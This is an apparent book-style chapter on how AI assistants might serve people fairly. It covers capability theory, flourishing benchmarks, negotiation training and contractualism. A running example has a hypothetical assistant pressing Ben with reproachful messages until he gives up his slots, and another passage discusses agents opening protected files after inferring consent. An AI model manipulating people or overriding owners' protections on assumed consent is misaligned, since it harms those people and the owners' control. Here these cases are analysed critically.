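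An interaction is permissible only if it leaves her at least one life in $Q^*$ and, for each of her best lives, a life that is at least as good on all her goals.

London and Heidari call a benefit to a person meaningful if it improves her real freedom or the best lives open to her. Their examples include a system that finds victims in collapsed buildings and one that builds web pages for a small business owner who can't afford a programmer. A voice-controlled speaker that plays music without a phone is a benefit only in a weak sense, because for most people it is a small convenience.

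London and Heidari's formula counts a change as improving a person's real freedom only if it gives her a new life that is better than some life already in $Q^*$. Someone trapped under a building may have no life in $Q^*$, so rescuing her would not count, although they clearly regard such cases as the most important. An easy fix is to also count any change that gives a person her first life above all the minimums.

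### A monitor in an older woman's home

In one of London and Heidari's cases, someone worried about an older relative buys a device that monitors her and reports back. The buyer cares most about the relative's safety, but she cares most about her privacy. Suppose a son buys the device for his mother, and her life now rates 6 for safety and 9 for privacy.

| What the son installs | Lives she can then choose (safety, privacy) | Verdict |
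|---|---|---|
| A monitor she can't switch off | (8, 3) | Impermissible |
| A monitor she can switch off | (6, 9) or (8, 3) | Permissible |
| A button that calls for help | (6, 9) or (8, 9) | Meaningful benefit |

The permanent monitor fails because it leaves her no option as good as (6, 9) on both goals. Two more points of safety can't make up for the lost privacy, since the model doesn't allow trade-offs between goals. The monitor with a switch removes none of her options, but the formula doesn't count it as a meaningful benefit because (8, 3) is worse than (6, 9) on privacy. That seems harsh if she would like to turn it on while she is ill.

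Installing the same device can involve several moral failures. If the son installs it for her own good, against her considered wishes, that is unjustified paternalism. If he threatens to stop helping her unless she accepts it, he coerces her, and if he hides what it records, he deceives her. If he installs it to make money from her data, he exploits her. Domination is the general case, in which someone has enough power to make her live as they want, whatever she values.

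An offer with unfair terms can be exploitative even if the person accepts it freely and with full information. Ana's assistant may have made such an offer when it proposed free data storage in return for permanent rights to Ben's afternoons.

### Paternalism

People who defend working from a list of goods usually say that the list protects capabilities and leaves functionings to the person, so a designer who uses it isn't telling people how to live. For example, someone who could take time off may work long hours because she loves her job, and London and Heidari would not force her to rest. But Robeyns notes that for small children, and for others who can't make responsible choices, we often have to look at functionings directly.

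London and Heidari allow some paternalism towards competent adults. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a woman who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in talking with a friend on a subway platform that she steps onto the downtown train, and he pulls her off. He is justified because he knows what she would choose if she were paying attention, she is missing a relevant fact, he has no time to tell her, and the tug on her arm harms her less than taking the wrong train would. An AI assistant will rarely meet all four conditions, since it can usually send a message instead. It will also often be wrong about what people value, which is why London and Heidari want designers to keep paternalism to a minimum.

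A person may also not care about an item on the list. If Ben no longer cares about his work, it seems odd to insist that the work is good for him. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that some defenders of objective goods deny that people have to care about a good to benefit from it. Capability theorists have an easier answer, because they can say that Ben benefits from being able to work, whether or not he works.

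### Measuring what people can do

Capabilities are hard to observe, since what people do reveals little about what else they could have done. An AI system that advises people has to infer their capabilities from what they write. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances prevent them from using their formal rights. The messages never state the obstacle outright. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advising her to apply for an emergency visa would be useless.

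Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 models tested, graded all the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample, its grades agreed closely with those of people from the regions concerned. Every model scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving advice the person could act on, by 0.81 points on average. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. It scored 4.76 for tone but only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, so a sympathetic tone is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

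### Scoring models for human flourishing

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, graded 28 language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The test has 1,229 questions, and each dimension $d$ gets three scores. $O_d$ is the share of factual questions answered correctly. $S_d$ is the average grade that AI judges give to free-text answers about that dimension. $T_d$ is their average grade for answers to other questions that touch on it. The overall score is a geometric mean of geometric means:

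$$\text{Score} = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{7} \sqrt[3]{O_d\, S_d\, T_d}\Big)^{1/7}$$

OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, which gives 43 for that dimension. Its overall score of 72 was the highest but still well short of the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The geometric mean works like the Nash product, applied to goods instead of people. A very low score on one dimension sharply lowers the overall score, and a 10% rise in any dimension has the same effect, so raising o3's faith score from 43 to 47.3 counts as much as raising its finance score from 88 to 96.8. Choosing the geometric mean is therefore a decision about how to weigh the dimensions, even without explicit weights.

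The benchmark also measures answers, not how well anyone's life goes. Many of the factual questions on health come from anatomy and medicine exams, and those on meaning come from a philosophy exam. Under the judges' rubric, harmful and useless answers both score zero.

The choice of dimensions matters as much as the weights. Six of the dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, without which o3 would have scored 78.

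People who agree on a list of basic goods may still disagree about what each one includes. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) kept the seven dimensions but had the judges apply Christian criteria. On the same revised set of questions, the average score of 20 models fell from 78 to 61. Grok 4, which had tied for first with 85, fell to 63, and a Qwen3 model took the lead with 70. A typical answer that recommended forgiving a friend for one's own healing scored poorly because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a duty.

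Nussbaum's list faces a similar challenge from the philosopher Alison Jaggar, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. One answer is to let the people affected decide the list together, though they may not agree. Skytland and colleagues at least disclose whose view of flourishing they apply, unlike a benchmark that presents itself as neutral.

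### Training models for collective agency

Researchers can also train a model to score well on a list of goods. At the company Integral AI, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, proposed that AI systems should aim at "collective agency", the endless expansion of agents' ability to act. It has four aspects:

- Knowledge is the growth of perception and understanding.
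- Benevolence is the commitment to strengthen the agency of others.
- Power is the ability to carry out one's intentions.
- Vitality is the ability to renew oneself, grow and endure.

They treat these four as inseparable and give them a single score. In that first experiment, a model graded its own answers and learned from the grades. Another model then preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained version 87% of the time.

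Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, extended the training to conflicts between two parties, using the language model Qwen3-14B. The training loop has four steps:

1. Pick a dilemma from a set of 1,100 and one of 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that insists on the best materials.
2. Let two copies of the model negotiate for up to seven rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
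3. If they have, one copy writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for collective agency. If they never agree, the score is 0.
4. Do this eight times for the same dilemma, then make the model more likely to negotiate as it did in the better attempts.

An attempt with score $r_i$ gets a training signal of $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ is the average of the eight scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Suppose one attempt scores 5, six score 4, and one fails to reach agreement and scores 0. The signals are about 0.98, 0.27 and $-2.57$, so the model mainly learns to avoid deadlock. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recognise that quick agreement may mean a premature compromise.

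The researchers had three models answer open-ended questions without negotiation, and compared the negotiating model with the untrained one and with a model trained alone for collective agency. GPT-5.2 chose the better answer in each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers dropped pairs where its verdict changed. The table shows how often the first model in each row won.

| Comparison | Collective agency, conflicts | Collective agency, open questions | Resolving conflicts |
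|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating against untrained | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Negotiating against trained alone | 51% | 40% | 73% |
| Trained alone against untrained | 58% | 69% | 42% |

The bottom row shows that training a model alone for collective agency raised its collective agency score, even on conflicts, but made it worse at resolving them. A model with a high score can therefore be less useful to two people who want different things.

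It is also unclear what the score measures. When GPT-5.2 used the same rubric to grade 100 of the plans that GPT-4o-mini had graded, their scores matched only 28% of the time and had a correlation of 0.24. GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time, so the two models seem to score collective agency consistently but differently. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training needs only the order of the scores, and that plans one model scored higher also got higher scores from the other on average. But plans that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 averaged 3.22 with GPT-5.2, and plans it scored 5 averaged 3.58, which is a small difference on which to base a claim about benevolence or vitality.

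A judge that reads only a plan can't tell whether anyone would gain knowledge or power from it. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiating model proposed guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, which it wrote "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". Both this plan and the untrained model's plan would fail if the client refused, but GPT-5.2 preferred the negotiating model's, partly because the untrained model had overpromised that its plan would ensure exoneration.

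Under the rubric, the judge should also reward plans in which everyone gains more, not compromises in which everyone loses a little. No such plan exists for one of the dilemmas, which involves two critical patients and a single ventilator. Ana and Ben's even split is also a compromise. The rubric sets no minimum for any particular person, so it protects Ben less than Nussbaum's list does.

### Minimums and totals

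Minimums create difficulties when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose people need 10 units of care to reach the minimum. Four patients have 9 units each, one has 2, and a hospital can provide 4 more. If the hospital tries to get as many people as possible to the minimum, it gives one unit to each of the four and leaves the worst-off patient with 2. If it gives priority to the worst-off patient, that patient gets all 4 units and nobody reaches the minimum. If it tries to reduce the total shortfall, the two choices are equally good, because each lowers the shortfall from 12 to 8.

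Adding up everyone's capabilities avoids the sharp cut-off, but large gains for healthy people can then outweigh one person's loss of basic care. Designers can combine the two approaches by securing the minimums first and then considering other gains. London and Heidari do something similar for a single person, judging further changes by that person's own goals once he or she is above every minimum.

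London and Heidari's model doesn't say how to divide things between people. If Ana and Ben each start out free to use the machine all day, the split takes away a life that each of them rates highest, so it breaks the second condition for both. London and Heidari limit the claim to life plans that don't interfere with other people's basic entitlements, but this resolves the conflict only when someone's basic entitlement is at stake.

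### If Ben earns his living with the machine

Suppose Ben runs jobs for paying clients and needs one slot a day, while Ana uses the machine for a hobby. Ana's assistant has persuaded Ben to let her have both slots, and he has no other way to earn money. Nussbaum counts being able to seek work as part of control over one's environment. If Ana's bookings shut Ben out, no life open to him reaches every minimum, so the arrangement is impermissible on London and Heidari's model, even though he now rates it at 4. The designer has to overrule a preference that Ana and Ben share, as one would expect from Kaplow and Shavell's theorem.

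If the afternoon stays open and Ben doesn't use it, he keeps the capability. The scheduler can lend the slot to Ana as long as Ben can take it back in time to earn a living. But if Ana's assistant makes him believe the slot is gone, he loses a resource, because London and Heidari count information as one.

The protection is weaker if Ben can earn as much on his laptop and used the machine only because he enjoyed it. He is then above the minimums either way, so whether he has lost out depends on his goals. London and Heidari treat these as fixed, and distinguish a person's considered values from passing preferences. Someone who thinks the messages merely made Ben feel guilty can say that he has lost out because his considered values haven't changed, while someone who thinks he has reconsidered will say that he hasn't lost out. Deciding who is right takes the same difficult judgement as deciding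 whether a preference is adaptive.

Lists that include how people feel protect Ben less. VanderWeele's domains include satisfaction with life as a whole, so Ana's assistant could raise Ben's happiness score while lowering his financial score. If the designer combines the two scores with a geometric mean, doubling his happiness score offsets halving his financial score.

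## Norms that the people affected could accept

If Ben and Ana agreed beforehand on how their assistants may behave, a designer may not have to decide whether Ben has really reconsidered. Suppose they agreed that each gets one slot, and that an assistant may ask for the other person's slot once a day, giving its reasons. Reproachful messages every evening break that rule, whatever Ben ends up wanting. Anyone can check this in the message log without estimating Ben's utility.

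The designer then asks which norms, or shared rules of conduct, the people affected could accept, instead of scoring outcomes. Philosophers call this approach contractualism. Some versions require that people actually agree to the norms, others that they would agree under ideal conditions, and others only that they have no good grounds to refuse.

### Norms fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer contractualism as a replacement for the preferentist theses they criticise. Their argument has roughly six steps:

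1. A person's preferences vary between situations and change over time, so they don't give an AI system one consistent target.
2. Developers already train chatbots on something else. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy.
3. A system that serves one person should therefore meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant.
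4. Its work also affects other people, who have different values and will probably never agree on a single scale for ranking outcomes.
5. They can more easily agree on limits to what each kind of system may do, because most of them gain from such limits and needn't settle every detail of its design.
6. Designers should therefore align each system with norms that the people it affects have negotiated, or would agree to.

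On this account, a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person's wishes and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. A self-driving car has a different role and should follow the rules of the road. By these standards, Ana's assistant may work hard to get her machine time, but it may not keep pressing Ben until he gives in.

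Annotators whose votes are used in training can end up answering the wrong question. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to it, since a majority may not notice insults aimed at a minority.

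The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, and the evidence for that step is thin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that no AI developer has an incentive to build a system equally devoted to everyone, whereas even selfish developers can gain from shared limits. But a company that expects to beat its rivals has less to gain from them. If negotiations fail and the systems hardly affect outsiders, each party can run its own system and lose only the benefits of cooperation. Otherwise, failure could lead to serious conflict, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties would then at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

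### Three kinds of agreement

The simplest version of contractualism requires actual consent. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. It must also be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. If Ana and Ben's alternative is a clash, neither gains from letting the other have both slots. The split is the only outcome in the table that gives both a reason to agree, so this test separates it from the monopolies, which the Pareto test could not do.

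After Ana's assistant has persuaded him, Ben values her having both slots at 4 and the split at 1, so he would gladly agree to give up the afternoon. The condition about manipulation rules out this agreement, but to apply it, a designer needs to know how Ben's wishes changed.

Harsanyi and Rawls used hypothetical agreement instead. They imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they would be. Harsanyi thought such a person should assume an equal chance of being anyone. Before the persuasion, Ana's monopoly is worth $(4+0)/2 = 2$ to this person and the split is worth 3. Rawls thought people behind the veil would judge each arrangement by its worst position, which also favours the split.

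After the persuasion, the monopoly is worth 4 in either position and the split only 2 on average, so both thinkers' reasoning favours the monopoly. The person behind the veil could instead choose a general rule about whether assistants may wear people down. If Ben's original payoffs count, allowing it is worth 2 and banning it 3. If his final payoffs count, allowing it is worth 4 and banning it still 3, because under a ban he never changes. The better rule therefore depends on which payoffs count, and someone still has to decide that, because the veil hides only who the person will be.

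Rawls avoided this problem by comparing people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. If machine slots count as a primary good, the worst position has no slots under Ana's monopoly and one under the split, whatever Ben wants.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. Before the persuasion, Ben is worse off by 3 under Ana's monopoly than under the split, while Ana is worse off by only 1 under the split. If those numbers are comparable, Ben has the stronger objection. After the persuasion he no longer objects, but Scanlon considers the reasons that anyone in a given position would have. Anyone in Ben's position has reason to reject a rule that lets assistants pester people until they stop objecting.

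| Test | Before persuasion | After persuasion | May assistants wear people down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Split | Ana has both slots, unless manipulation voids the deal | Ben says no beforehand and may say yes afterwards |
| Veil of ignorance, using payoffs | Split | Ana has both slots | Depends on which of Ben's payoffs count |
| Veil of ignorance, using slots | Split | Split | No, if it costs someone their slot |
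| Reasonable rejection | Split | Depends on whether Ben's position or his current wishes count | No |

Scanlon's test protects Ben best, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably" rejecting a principle. Bob, who wants heretics punished, considers his objection to sparing them reasonable. A designer who overrules him needs a view about which reasons are good, and people may disagree about that as much as about outcomes.

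### What people choose as a compromise

Some theorists treat the Nash product as a formula for what rational bargainers would agree to. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people find its recommendations more sensible than those of the utilitarian sum. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or make medical visits cheaper. Participants picked the "best compromise". The table shows one scenario, with each group's average saving in dollars per visit.

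| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, but proposal three has the highest product. Such disagreements are rare when savings can only be 1, 51 or 101. Moore and colleagues found them in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios and used 18 of those 162.

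The participants were US adults who did paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. Of the 3,239 people who took a qualifying test on reading charts, 646 passed. In the main experiment, some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose areas represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, or both. Each row of the next table covers 216 answers to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed.

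| What participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

Random guessing would pick each option a third of the time. The area chart should have favoured the sum, but the product did best with it. The numbers alone seem to have confused many people, who chose the best option only 42% of the time even when both rules agreed on it.

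The product also beat the worst-off rule and a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever their recommendations differed. But at two moderate penalty sizes, the penalised sum always picked the same option as the product. The participants may therefore have wanted a high total with limited inequality, without thinking about anything like bargaining.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what people would accept for themselves. Participants judged as outsiders, and none belonged to a group that would save one dollar while others saved a hundred. The word "compromise" may also have drawn them towards the middle option. Because all three groups had the same benchmark, the results can't show whether people would still like the product's answer when one side can threaten the other.

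The choice of rule may also matter less often than the debate about it suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of value judgements, the results differed in about 1.5% of cases or fewer.

### Cheaper substitutes for bargaining

Ana and Ben can't hold a meeting about every booking. Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system approximates the agreement people would reach and works harder at this only when the effort is worthwhile. It can choose among several methods, which run roughly from the most costly to the cheapest:

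- **Actual bargaining.** The people affected negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly.
- **Virtual bargaining.** The system models each person's interests and simulates their negotiation.
- **Universalisation.** The system imagines what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule.
- **Stored rules.** The system applies a rule that came out of earlier agreements.

Levine and colleagues suggest one way to formalise the choice. The system picks the method $m$ that maximises

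$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method.

Suppose the scheduler's stored rule is one slot each. On an ordinary day, this gives Ana and Ben 3 each, for a product of 9. On an unusual day, when one of them has a deadline, the rule gives them only 1 each, while a negotiated swap would still give them 3 each. If simulating the negotiation subtracts 1 from the product and the chance of an unusual day is $p$, the expected product is $9(1-p) + p = 9 - 8p$ with the rule and $9 - 1 = 8$ with the simulation. The scheduler should therefore simulate a negotiation when $p$ is above $1/8$.

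However, the formula loses one attraction of the Nash product, which is that rescaling Ana's utilities doesn't affect which option it favours. If the scheduler multiplies her utilities by ten, the products grow tenfold while the cost stays at 1, so the threshold falls to one in eighty. A designer who subtracts a cost from the product therefore has to fix the scale of people's utilities.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases of the kind AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models prompted to follow rules gave short but often wrong answers, while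 those prompted to simulate bargaining gave long answers that were nearly always correct. Prompting the models to choose a method first gave results in between on both length and accuracy, and helped the smallest model most.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the answer that a simulated bargain should reach. The high score for simulated bargaining therefore shows that models can carry out this reasoning, but not that real owners would be happy to find their files open. An agent that often reasons this way may wrongly conclude that someone would consent, and that person may find out only afterwards.

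The link between rules and agreements still helps a system recognise when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban helps nobody. Similarly, a scheduler could let Ana use Ben's slot while he is on holiday, provided he has said he doesn't mind.

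### Conventions without shared values

Societies may function with much less agreement than contractualists seek. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that people share a hidden objective and disagree only through misunderstanding. In their view, people want different things, and they live together because customs, courts and other institutions settle or prevent their conflicts.

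Their theory explains how people learn what is appropriate in each setting. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a community-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it. Some norms can be written down as rules, but others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, can't.

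An AI system should then learn the norms of the setting it works in. For example, swearing is acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a kindergarten assistant. Leibo and colleagues would rather have many systems that different communities can customise than one system with a single standard, which might fail to satisfy anyone because it tries to please everyone.

In Ana and Ben's office, the custom might be that each person gets one slot, or that whoever arrives first takes the whole day. The assistants should follow the custom that colleagues actually uphold, even if neither Ana nor Ben thinks it ideal. If colleagues disapprove of pestering, it remains inappropriate even after it has worked on Ben, because one person alone can't change a norm among strangers.

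This protects Ben less if he and Ana are friends. Leibo and colleagues think that what is appropriate between friends depends on their own history. If Ana takes both slots for months and Ben never complains, her taking both may become the convention between them.

Communities can also uphold terrible norms. Leibo and colleagues mention slavery, which many people once considered appropriate. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and others showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, and that people ask women more often. An assistant that learned its norms from an office with this pattern might expect women to give up their slots. Leibo and colleagues accept that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good". They put some hope in competition, since small groups can try out different norms and successful ones can spread. But people who suffer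 under a bad norm may wait a long time for a better one to reach them.

Contractualists have a better reply. If a norm is only an easier substitute for agreement, an AI system can check whether the people the norm burdens would accept it, and challenge the norm if they wouldn't. This check fails when people have adapted to the norm and say they don't mind. In that case a designer needs Scanlon's test of whether anyone in their position could reasonably reject the norm, or a list of capabilities that no custom may take away.

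### The reasons behind a choice

Neither local customs nor preferences record why people accept them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which give some structure to what can count as a value or a norm. For example, a model might admit only considerations that people regard as part of living well, or only rules that a real community practises. It might also require that the person who held an old value see the new one as an improvement. Principles in plain text lack this structure. One public consultation on AI produced the principle that "The AI should be fun", which doesn't specify when or how.

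Edelman and colleagues are more optimistic about shared values than Leibo and colleagues. They hope that many conflicts will shrink once people explain what they care about. Their main evidence is a study by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which collected values in five steps:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
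2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. It could ask about their own past choices or about people they admired.
3. It removed considerations that were only a means to something else and put the rest on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser.
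5. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. An algorithm for ranking web pages then found the values that came out on top of this "moral graph".

The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a values card, and together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. People who at first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl what the Bible says often turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors she trusts. Informed autonomy, the value that women with experience of the decision named most often, rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

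When participants saw their own value next to its neighbours in the graph, 89% thought it had ended up in a fair place. (Edelman and colleagues later described this as agreement that both the process and its output were fair, which is a broader claim than the question supports.)

Some of this agreement may have come from GPT-4's stories, which the researchers designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They admit they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could have tested this by also showing stories in which the same people moved in the opposite direction. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were deciding how a chatbot should advise strangers. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method doesn't suit conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and they left out the roughly 4% of cases where no value could reconcile the two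 sides. The results therefore don't refute Leibo and colleagues, who are concerned with those conflicts.

The interviews could still help with Ben. If an interviewer asked what he paid attention to when he gave up the afternoon, he might mention Ana's deadline and what the team needs. Or he might say that he wanted the messages to stop, which is only a means to some peace in the evening. The designer could then treat the two cases differently even though Ben's preferences are the same in both. But if, because of the messages, Ben has come to think of giving way as considerate, he will sincerely say so. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

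### Absent people and unequal power

Ana and Ben can reach an agreement that is fair to both of them but unfair to their neighbour Carla, who also needs the machine and wasn't there. A system that simulates bargaining can include her, along with children and people not yet born, which makes it better than actual consent in this respect. But somebody has to build the model of Carla, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know it exists, so asking her is safer when she can be reached.

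Self-interested bargainers may also have no reason to invite Carla. Levine and colleagues' contract has to benefit everyone who joins it, and if Carla has nothing to offer, Ana and Ben do better without her. Voluntary trade has the same weakness. Scanlon's version handles this better, because Carla can have a good reason to reject a rule even if nobody needs her cooperation.

Those who do take part may have unequal power. Suppose Ana owns the machine. If talks fail, she keeps both slots, so the benchmark is (4, 0). No outcome in the table gives her more than 4, and the split would give her 1 less. Without side payments, no agreement would benefit them both, and Ben gets nothing.

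Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two repairs. The first requires a fair starting position, for instance by calculating the bargain as if neither person owned the machine. The second requires that the agreement be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Both help Ben, but both assume an idea of fairness, which the agreement was supposed to supply. Someone who thinks Ana earned the machine will reject a starting position that ignores her ownership.

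### Preferences inside the agreement

Contractualism was meant to replace preference satisfaction, but it is hard to predict what people would agree to without knowing what they want. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they measure mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare. If a scheduler simulates a negotiation with Ben after he has been persuaded, the simulated Ben will agree to let Ana have the machine. Hypothetical agreement can therefore be as easy to manipulate as the sum of utilities.

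One reply, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that preferences can serve as evidence without being the goal, because they think people construct their preferences from values and reasons. Similarly, a doctor uses a patient's reports of pain to diagnose an illness, but doesn't treat the reports as the illness. The distinction is sensible, but a scheduler still has to decide when Ben's preferences are good evidence, and Ana's assistant has given it a reason to doubt them.

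A designer could also let people bargain over something other than preferences. Levine and colleagues think much of their framework would still work if it used shared values or Scanlon's test instead. Ana and Ben could bargain over slots, or over being able to earn a living. But the agreement would then have the same weaknesses as whatever measure it used in place of preferences.

Fixing the rule before the persuasion begins avoids some of these problems, because Ben gets a say before his views are changed. It doesn't help if Ana's assistant starts persuading him earlier, or drafts the rule and presents it as the only practical option. Ben could have his own assistant check the draft, but the earlier experiments on persuasion suggest that models can also influence the people they advise without being told to. Ana and Ben could at least discuss the rule without their assistants, which is feasible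 for a shared machine but much less so for a national power grid.

The rule also has to allow for people who change their minds for good reasons. Ana and Ben might agree that either of them can give up a slot permanently, but only after a month without either assistant mentioning the subject. The wait is a minor inconvenience if Ben is giving up his slot because he has a faster laptop, and it gives him time to reconsider if the messages changed his mind.
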